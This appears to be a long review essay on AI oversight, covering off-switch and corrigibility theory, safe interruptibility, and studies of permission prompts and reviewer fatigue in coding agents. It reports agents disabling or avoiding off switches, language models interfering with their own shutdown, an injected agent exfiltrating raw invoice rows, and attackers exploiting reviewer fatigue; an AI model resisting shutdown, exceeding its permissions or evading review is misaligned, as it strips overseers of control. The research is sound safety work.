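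One reply is that an agent should sometimes disobey. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, note that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. They prove that when a person makes mistakes, a robot that works out her preferences from her orders can do better than one that obeys every order. The proof assumes that the robot correctly models what she might care about. When the model leaves something out, the robot disobeys more than it should and can do worse than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of obedience while such models are imperfect. This seems clearly right for a mailbox agent, since an owner who mistakenly refuses a deletion can allow it later, but may not be able to undo a mistaken deletion.

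The basic game also leaves out the demands that prompts make on the human's attention. With the more reliable agent, even a perfect judge adds only 1 to the expected value, so a prompt isn't worth showing if the time and interruption take away more than that. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) criticises evaluations of approval gates for language-model agents because they tend to assume a perfect reviewer who is always available, when each request uses up some of a limited supply of attention.

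### When the agent and the human know different things

In the original game the human knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an agent can then do better by sometimes not asking the human, even if the human is perfectly rational.

In their example, a user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The agent has code for deleting some files, which is equally likely to be legacy code that works only on 1.0 or modern code that works only on 2.0, and only the agent knows which. Code that works has a payoff of 3 on 1.0 and 5 on 2.0. Legacy code fails harmlessly on 2.0, with a payoff of -1, but modern code crashes the computer on 1.0, with a payoff of -5.

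If the agent always asks, the user's best plan is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which gives an average result of 1. The best joint plan is for the agent to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code, which raises the average to 1.75. The agent then skips the request when a mistake would do little damage, and a user who knows the plan can infer from a request that the code is modern.

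They could do better still if the prompt stated which version the code was for. The user would then approve exactly the code that works, and always asking would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that always deferring is among the best plans if the agent can tell a rational human everything it has observed. In some of their games, though, if the agent can send a slightly richer message, or the human is better informed, the best plan has the agent ask less often.

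### An agent that is certain of its goal

The agent in the game has a reason to defer because it is uncertain about U. If it were certain, a perfect judge could only confirm its belief, and a fallible one could only make the result worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler would be a poor judge of when to stop it, so an off switch within the child's reach would be a bad idea.

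They also work out the balance between uncertainty and human error for a case in which the agent's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the agent's best alternative is

σ² × (average sensitivity of her approval to U) - |μ| × (probability that she overrules the agent's best guess).

The first term grows when the agent is less certain and when her decisions depend more closely on whether the action is good. The second is the expected loss if her corrections came at random. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has a related result, that an agent facing a human of limited rationality will leave its off switch working only if the agent is uncertain.

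In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, so a designer cannot just make the agent as uncertain as possible. Usefulness fell more steeply when the agent had more actions to choose from, as a general-purpose agent does.

The agent's uncertainty may also run out. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute over this between Russell's research centre at Berkeley and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation. MIRI objects that an agent could keep learning about people's preferences until it had nothing left to learn from them, and would then have no reason to defer. It might even avoid shutdown early on so that it could finish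 learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged a similar limit. In their game, the human's decision is the only source of information about U, and an agent with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

An agent can learn what people want only if the true answer was among the possibilities it started with. This limits a reply open to defenders of the off-switch game, that an agent no longer needs stopping once it has correctly learned what people want. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It would have a reason to ask people about colours, but not about whether they wanted paperclips.

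Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens when the agent's model is wrong from the start. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider theory of human-AI cooperation to which the off-switch game belongs. In Carey's games, the agent has a 10% chance of a programming error that reverses a sign in its reward function, and it cannot detect the error. A faulty agent ignores the instruction to shut down because it calculates that continuing is better for the human. In half of the faulty cases, the human loses 50 as a result, which makes the expected value of the whole game negative whatever she does. If the programmers hard-code the agent to obey the shutdown instruction, she has a strategy worth 0.9. But if the agent can avoid the situations in which the shutdown button works, the losses return.

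Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button", and argues for a small, simple shutdown module that programmers can verify and that works even when the rest of the system contains serious errors. The agent should also have no incentive to damage or avoid the module. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent that maximises a single reward cannot meet all five criteria for accepting correction, taken from earlier work, in every environment where it could be shut down, tamper with its reward or cause a catastrophe. The paper instead proposes several separate rewards in a strict order of priority, with safety above the task.

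### Interruptions and what an agent learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to favour actions that bring more numerical reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes how interruptions can distort this learning. A warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which is more important. It rains half of the time, and when it does, an operator shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it gets no reward for that trip. A trip outside is then worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay in and sort, even though the operator only wanted to keep it dry. A robot that could reach its own off switch might learn to disable it instead.

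Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour. Nothing in the environment tells the agent that someone has stopped it. It simply follows a different set of instructions for a while, as though it had chosen to. They define an interruption scheme with three parts:

- a trigger, which determines from what has happened so far whether to interrupt the agent, for instance because an operator has sent a signal or the robot is near a cliff;
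- a cap on the probability that the interruption takes effect once something has triggered it, which rises towards 1 over time;
- an interruption policy, which is what the agent does while interrupted, such as stopping all movement or backing away from the cliff.

An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to behave as well as it would if nobody were going to interrupt it again. A safely interruptible warehouse robot would keep going outside even though the operator could keep bringing it in.

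A learning method passes or fails this test depending on how it estimates the value of an action. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep a table with an estimate for every action in every situation. After each step, they adjust the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of what comes next. Q-learning takes the value of what comes next to be that of the best action available in the new situation, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes there.

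In a simplified version of the warehouse, the robot chooses between one trip outside and one round of sorting, and a reward one step later counts for 0.9 of its value. The best thing the robot can do outside is carry a box, worth 1. Q-learning therefore values stepping outside at 0.9, even if the operator then stops the robot, which is more than the 0.6 for sorting. Sarsa's estimate includes the forced stops, which are worth 0 and happen half of the time, so it settles around 0.45 and the robot stays indoors.

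Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, provided that the agent still tries every action in every situation often enough, and that standard Sarsa is not. A small change fixes Sarsa. When someone interrupts the agent, it updates its table with an action drawn from its own policy, in place of the action the interruption forced on it. ** 

The 2017 paper describes the same repair as a correction equal to the difference that the policy change makes to the update. For Q-learning that difference is zero, so Q-learning needs no correction.

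Under the scheme that gives this guarantee, the button can fail even when an operator needs it to work the first time, such as when a child is in the robot's path. The scheme includes the cap because the agent might never explore enough to learn the task if interruptions always took effect. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, with its constant set to 1, a press still fails one time in ten in a situation the agent has met a hundred times. A smaller constant makes failures rarer but slows the learning.

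Orseau and Armstrong suspected that the two methods differ because Sarsa learns about the policy it is following, while Q-learning learns about the best one. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) shows that this distinction does not reliably predict which methods ignore interruptions. One extension of Sarsa behaves like Q-learning, but another does not. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, reports that a version of Sarsa that learns from the modified action tries to disable the off switch. Builders therefore have to check the specific algorithm they use.

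In the off-switch game, the agent should treat a stop as evidence that its action was bad. A safely interruptible agent, by contrast, should learn nothing from a stop, because Orseau and Armstrong assume that the operator has already given it the right reward function. A mailbox owner could want the agent to learn from a stop if she stopped it because it was deleting her solicitor's letters, but not to become wary of deleting newsletters if she stopped it because her train was about to enter a tunnel.

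### From learning theory to language models

Agents built on language models do not obviously fit either mathematical model. Neth grants that nothing in the transformer, the neural-network design behind language models, clearly corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected value. A mailbox agent asks before deleting because its developer trained it to or because the surrounding software makes it wait. It need not have calculated E[max(U, 0)].

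The people who design the gate can still use the arithmetic, whatever happens inside the language model. They can estimate how often the agent is wrong, how much harm its errors do and how many the user catches, then decide whether the agent should ask first, act alone or lose access to the operation. Researchers have also tried to produce the incentive through training. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent chooses at each step between acting and asking, and learns from rewards when to ask, without any built-in uncertainty about what the human wants. The off-switch game is the special case with one step, in which the human always checks and can only permit the action or shut the agent down.

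Safe interruptibility is harder to apply to language models. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa cover agents with a finite table of situations and actions. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the result extends to policy search, the family that includes most reinforcement learning for language models. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so interrupting it does not change them at the time. The bias could enter later if the developer trained on records of interrupted runs.

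Developers already use one kind of interruption to train models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a method that cuts off any response over a length limit, gives it zero reward and tightens the limit from round to round, so that the model learns to reason more briefly. If a developer gave zero reward to every run that a user had stopped, the model might learn to avoid being stopped, perhaps by asking fewer questions or finishing before the user could react.

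For language-model agents, "interruptible" can also mean able to adapt when a user changes a request mid-task. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests this in web agents by having the user add to, revise or withdraw part of the request, by default about 60% of the way through the task. An agent could do well on this test and still fail to halt promptly on command.

Some language models have interfered with their own shutdown in experiments, though researchers disagree about what the results imply for ordinary use. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a possible remedy from Cullen and colleagues, who train agents to have no preference about how long they run. The agents collect coins in a simple game and can press buttons that extend it. The reward encourages them to vary the game's length at random and to collect as many coins as they can in whatever time they have.

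The mail service can cut off the agent's access when the mailbox's owner presses stop, whether or not such training has succeeded. This safeguard resembles the small, separate module that Carey recommends. It protects the owner only if the agent has no other way into the mailbox, such as a second password or a scheduled job that keeps running after the agent has stopped.

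## Permission prompts in Claude Code and how often people catch a dangerous command

The mailbox owner who approved 85% of the bad batches was a made-up example, but there is now some evidence about real people. Much of it concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs shell commands on a programmer's own computer. Shell commands are typed instructions that can do nearly anything the programmer could do, from listing a folder to wiping a database.

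### What Claude Code asked and how users answered

Claude Code originally could read files freely by default but had to stop for approval before changing a file or running a shell command. Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, calls this setting Manual mode and recommends it for sensitive work. Its prompts are approval gates in the full sense because the software around the model makes the agent wait, whereas OpenAI's Operator relies on the model's training to ask for confirmation. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a separate AI model reviews actions in the user's place. Enterprise sessions still start in Manual mode.

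Users of Manual mode rarely refused a permission prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that they approved 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. The rise is hard to interpret because users may have grown less attentive, but newer models may also have proposed fewer commands that anyone would want to refuse.

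Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users rejected 39% of those plans. Anthropic takes the contrast with permission prompts as a sign that people examine plans but click through prompts. That is plausible, since a plan covers all the work in advance, while prompts can number in the hundreds per day. But people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. A programmer may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, whereas few people care how the agent lists a folder. The 39% rejection rate is therefore evidence that users are willing to refuse the agent, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch.

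### Allow-rules and bypass mode

Many users have set up Claude Code to show them fewer prompts. They can write an allow-rule, which approves in advance every command that fits a pattern. A narrow rule might approve only one code formatter, while a broad one might approve any command that begins with "python". The broad rule approves almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger.

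Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which it considers equivalent in practice. It is unclear whether these two figures are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that removed most of the protection.

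Users can also turn on bypass mode, which skips nearly all prompts. Anthropic recommends it only inside an isolated container or virtual machine. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and 62% of users have tried it or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

OpenAI saw the same habits among its staff. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python", and others avoided the prompts by switching to Full Access, where the surrounding software enforces no limits. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, traces 80 of them partly to users who let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports cannot show how common such damage is, because people who bypassed the prompts and lost nothing had no reason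 to file one.

An allow-rule also outlasts the situation in which someone wrote it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, concludes that "always allow" choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the user trusts. A programmer might approve all Python commands because the agent is running harmless tests. Three weeks later, the same rule will let the agent run a script that migrates the customer database.

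### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To find out what people catch when they do see a permission prompt, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers used Claude Code in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that it was about permission prompts.

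Testers refused the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. Auto mode's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

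If either a tester or the reviewer could veto a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only 6 more than the reviewer stopped alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the reviewer missed. They caught only 6, which suggests that the commands the reviewer missed were also harder than average for people.

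The testers also caught a smaller share of dangerous commands as they answered more prompts, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but Anthropic does not explain how the researchers chose when to swap the prompt. If they did not choose at random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along.

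Testers who had just begun the session still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue during the session cannot be the main problem. They may have brought a habit of approving commands from their own work, may not have understood the command, or may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could matter.

The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, close to the 85% assumed for the fallible mailbox owner. Using their rate instead of hers, with the other numbers unchanged, lowers the value of asking for approval from -1.1 to about -1.2. At the rate for testers who had answered 50 or more prompts, the value is -1.9, hardly better than the -2 for an agent that never asks.

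### How much the figures can support

Anthropic sells Claude Code, paid for the experiment and used the results to justify a change that also makes the product more attractive. It does not list the dangerous commands, so outsiders cannot check whether the selection suited its reviewer. This casts more doubt on the reviewer's 89% catch rate than on the testers' 13.6%. But even half the reviewer's rate would be more than three times the testers'. Anthropic had also published a less favorable test in March, in which an earlier version of the reviewer missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions.

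A catch rate, like OpenAI's confirmation recall, means little without the rate of false alarms. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the reviewer refused in this experiment. In the March tests, Anthropic found the reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in ordinary internal use, which suggests its 89% catch rate did not come from refusing indiscriminately.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an outside commentary, Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompting. But he points to the 11% of commands that the reviewer would have let through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists prompt injection.

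The testers were working on somebody else's code, in an environment where nothing of theirs could break. This is the best reason to doubt that the 13.6% figure applies to working programmers, who might look harder at a command that could erase their own project. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 76.6% of 107 software practitioners said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests. The artificial setting is a weaker reason to doubt the decline during the session, because the testers had as little stake in the code at the start as at the end. It also does little to explain why users with real projects write rules that approve everything.

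High stakes do not reliably make people careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. For six of seven types of action, developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving without close review more often than other developers did. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Knowing the risks evidently isn't enough to make people review actions closely, though I would not conclude that it makes them careless.

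Evidence from real sessions supports the experiment's finding, though it is weaker. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so people with riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data.

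The 97% approval rate is the weakest evidence of inattention, although Anthropic writes that a rate so high suggests many users click by reflex. Most commands are harmless and should be approved. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex approved 99.1% of the requests it received from internal users, and boredom can't explain that rate. If 10 prompts in 1,000 are dangerous, a perfect judge approves 99% of prompts and someone who never reads them approves 100%. Their approval rates differ by only one percentage point, although the judge catches every dangerous command and the other person catches none. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment, because the researchers planted a command that everyone should have refused.

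In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Wu and colleagues found that careful habits in reviewing code do not carry over to approving actions. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. Both surveys rely on volunteers describing their own behavior, and people tend to overstate their diligence.

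People can do much better than 13.6% in other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 34 people without software backgrounds to approve or refuse each of 18 actions in an agent's simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and still approved 94.1% of the actions the task required.

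Several things made the job easier for Yan's participants. The prompts described each action in ordinary language, and supervising the whole day took under two and a half minutes. More than a third of the actions deserved a refusal, so participants met one every few prompts, while Anthropic's testers met one in a whole session. Yan's task was harder in another respect, because users might welcome some of the unrequested actions. For example, 30 of the 34 participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered, but together they show that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention.

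Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In March it conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. The experiment does not show how many people do this. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result would look the same if one tester in seven read every prompt or if every tester read one prompt in seven. In the second case, intending to review high-stakes changes would not be enough to follow Anthropic's advice reliably. In either case, an ordinary user of these prompts had little chance to oversee the agent.

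### Earlier research on warnings and app permissions

Habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, was a familiar problem in computer security long before AI agents. Browsers warn users when they cannot verify a website's identity. In the laboratory experiment described in *Crying Wolf* (Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues, 2009), between 55% and 100% of participants ignored such warnings, depending on the browser (Computerwoche, *Security certificate warnings don't work, researchers say*).

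Early Android phones showed a list of permissions before the user installed an app. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues examined whether people paid attention to this list. Egelman (2012), one of the researchers, reported in a talk that only 17% of participants in their laboratory experiment looked at the permissions during installation, and 42% did not know that permissions existed.

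People heed some warnings. *Alice in Warningland*, a field study of more than 25 million real browser warnings, found that users clicked through only a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's warnings about unverified connections. Such browser warnings are rare and usually justified, while a coding agent may ask for permission every few seconds. Frequency seems to matter. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) found in a field experiment that people heeded permission warnings on their phones less and less over three weeks. The decline was much smaller among people whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

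Something similar may be happening to people who review the finished code that agents submit. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed such code in public software projects. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. Over the same months, the approval rate for code written by human programmers fell in the same projects.

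The agents received updates during the period, and if their code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it and had less to comment on. Yu and colleagues take this explanation seriously, but they think the drop in comments favours habituation, because a reviewer who had merely learned to trust the agent would keep inspecting as closely. I find this less convincing than they do, since people reasonably check trusted colleagues less. Without a measure of how good the code was, we can't tell from the data which explanation is right. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), again found changes in reviewers' behaviour, but not the decline in the language of their comments that one might expect from habituation.

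### When asking more often lowers safety

In June 2026, Turan published a model of how prompts about harmless actions can make a person miss the next dangerous one. Turan treats attention as a limited supply. In the model, a program called a guard scores the risk of each action an agent proposes, lets low-scoring actions through and asks a person about the rest. Lowering the score at which the guard asks makes it ask more often. A dangerous action can get through because the guard scored it too low to ask or because the person was too tired to notice it.

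The person's reliability r, meaning the probability that she catches a dangerous action put in front of her, depends on ℓ, the number of requests she has reviewed so far:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 - 0.02 × max(0, ℓ - C))

C is her capacity, the number of requests she can review before she begins to tire. If C is 25, she catches everything in the first 25 requests. Her catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each request, reaching 50% at the fiftieth and 20% at the sixty-fifth, where it stays.

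In an invented example, an agent proposes 100 actions in a day, 10 of them dangerous, and C is 25. The guard's 10 highest-scoring actions include 5 of the dangerous ones, its top 30 include 9, and its top 60 include all 10. The dangerous actions are spread evenly among the requests the person sees.

| Requests shown to the person | Dangerous actions the guard lets through | Her average reliability | Dangerous actions she misses | Total that get through |
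|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 100% | 0 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 1 | 99% | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 60 | 0 | 79% | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0 | 55.6% | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Raising the number of requests from 10 to 30 helps a great deal, because the reviewer sees four more dangerous actions while she is still fresh. Raising it from 30 to 60 shows her the last dangerous action along with 29 harmless ones, and she is tired for much of the second half. Asking about everything lets through four times as many dangerous actions as asking about 30, and is hardly better than asking about 10.

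Turan's simulation used 125 coding-agent actions, many of them chosen to be difficult. When the reviewer's capacity, a measure of stamina, was 25, the safest policy was to ask about 64% of the actions, which let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Asking about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. At a capacity of 50, the safest policy was to ask about 72% of the actions.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, a guard that requested approval for 88% of routine actions tired the reviewer so quickly that the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. With a guard that requested approval for 26%, attacks began to succeed after roughly 100.

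This result comes from a model, and Turan acknowledges assuming the shape of the fatigue curve instead of measuring it in people. The result depends mostly on that assumption, because if a person's reliability never fell, showing them more of the dangerous actions could only help. Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), where the simulated person goes through a warm-up phase before fatigue sets in.

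The reviewer in the model catches 100% of dangerous actions at first and never less than 20%, whereas Anthropic's testers started at about 17%. As a rough check, suppose that a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that, a crude reading of the two figures Anthropic published. The four policies in the example then let through 9.2, 8.5, 8.5 and 8.9 of the 10 dangerous actions. Asking about every action is still slightly worse than asking about 30, but every policy fails badly because the reviewer misses most of the dangerous actions she sees, even when she is fresh.

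Yan's experiment also gives some reason to doubt that fewer prompts are enough. In a second group, an automated reviewer handled 8 of the 18 actions, so each participant saw only 10 prompts. This group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no better than the 59.6% among people who saw all 18. A third group set rules in advance. They mostly chose "ask me", saw about 11 prompts on average and approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that reached them. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so these results do not refute the model, but they suggest that an unhurried person who sees few prompts can still approve actions she never asked for.

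In the example, raising a fresh reviewer's catch rate has a much larger effect than changing how often the guard prompts her. If she caught 60% of the dangerous actions she reviewed, about the rate in Yan's first group, and kept that up for 30 requests, the number that got through would fall from 8.5 to 4.6.

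## What an approval request should show

An approval request can leave out the fact that matters, so even someone who reads every request carefully can approve the wrong thing. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note containing a prompt injection and copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor.

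In this request, the agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. The send is forbidden only because of what the user said at the start and where the file's contents came from, and a prompt that shows only the next step includes neither. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, meaning an action that is permitted by itself but completes something the user prohibited. By contrast, a reviewer can see a local violation, such as a transfer to a barred recipient, in the request itself.

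Approvers tend to check the parts of a request that, in this case, seem harmless. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% of practitioners said they check which file a request names, and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title. A more suspicious approver could open report.csv and would probably notice rows where she expected totals. But a file's contents do not always show where they came from. A list of email addresses looks the same whether the agent took it from a public directory or a confidential complaints file.

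### Four versions of the same request

Hossain and colleagues tested whether showing people more would help. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and asked them to approve or refuse an agent's actions in email and calendars, cloud documents and purchasing. Each volunteer made 12 decisions after two practice ones, which gave 960 decisions in total. Half of the requests were harmful. The volunteers worked in four groups of 20, and each group saw a different interface:

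- a conventional prompt, with a short description of the next action;
- a detailed prompt, which added the exact details of the tool call;
- a log, which added the user's original instruction and everything the agent had done, in time order;
- a "Cumulative Consent Ledger", which contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the result of the pending action.

In the invoice case, the ledger quotes the user's restriction at the top. Below that, it shows the file's history and the exact transfer the agent wants to make. A statement just above the buttons connects them, beginning "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The approver can open the recorded events behind this statement. The ledger does not label the transfer a violation, so she has to compare it with the restriction herself.

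| | Conventional prompt | Detailed prompt | Log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 8.3% | 10.0% | 12.5% | 14.2% |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score (higher is more demanding) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

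Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Harmful approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the conventional prompt and the log, and by another 8.3 points when the ledger reorganised the log's contents. The evidence for the second drop is weak. After Hossain and colleagues adjusted for the type, length and order of the tasks, the estimated difference was 7.9 points in the ledger's favour, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points in its favour to 3.8 points against it, a range that includes zero. They did not preregister the study (commit to an analysis before seeing the data), and they describe the results as exploratory. People decided about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log.

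The ledger did not help when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. In those cases, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with the log and the same number with the ledger. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a file that has passed through several others, and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

The volunteers refused 45% of harmful requests even with the conventional prompt, more than three times the share that Anthropic's testers refused. They may have been more suspicious because half of the requests they saw were harmful. The trade-off also changes when harmful requests are rare. If 10 of 1,000 requests were harmful and people made errors at the rates in the table, they would stop about three more harmful actions with the ledger than with the conventional prompt. They would also refuse about 58 more harmless ones and, at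 the median times, take 4.7 more hours in total to decide. That could be worthwhile if each harmful action would leak a client's accounts, but not if it would archive the wrong newsletter. A request this detailed therefore makes sense for a small number of serious actions.

### Where the summary gets its facts

An approver who relies on a summary also relies on whatever produced it. The software behind the ledger records the agent's tool calls and ignores the agent's account of them. When the agent writes a file, a tracker marks it as descended from every source used to make it, even if the agent copied nothing sensitive from them. This is cautious, but knowing a file's sources isn't enough to decide the invoice case, because legitimate totals also come from the raw rows. The software has to check how the agent derived the file against the user's restriction.

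In the experiment with volunteers, the ledger's statements were correct. In a separate test without people, the software flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. When Hossain and colleagues withheld part of the record, it caught only 64% of cumulative violations. An approver who sees no warning on a clear, well-organised screen may well trust it more than she would a bare prompt. Hossain and colleagues therefore want every statement to link to its evidence and every gap in the evidence to be marked. They have not yet tested whether people notice when a summary is wrong.

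*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that works in a web browser. It shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and checked its work. One of the 9 completed attempts to order a pizza ended in an error, as did 5 of the 10 to collect tuna recipes and 10 of the 12 to calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. One participant who ordered a pizza with side dishes read in the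 agent's log that it had put three items in the basket and believed this, although the basket held two.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when shown a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% when shown a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the displays, so differences in difficulty may explain some of this gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart makes that mistake easy because it can show a sensible sequence of steps without showing that the agent carried one out badly.

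Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface around the checklist, with links from each item to the relevant part of the log. Twelve new participants each judged four finished runs with it and four with the ordinary log. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new interface, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary log. Their overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the ordinary log. With so few participants, both differences could be due to chance. Judging by the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the gain in accuracy came entirely from accepting more of the correct answers.

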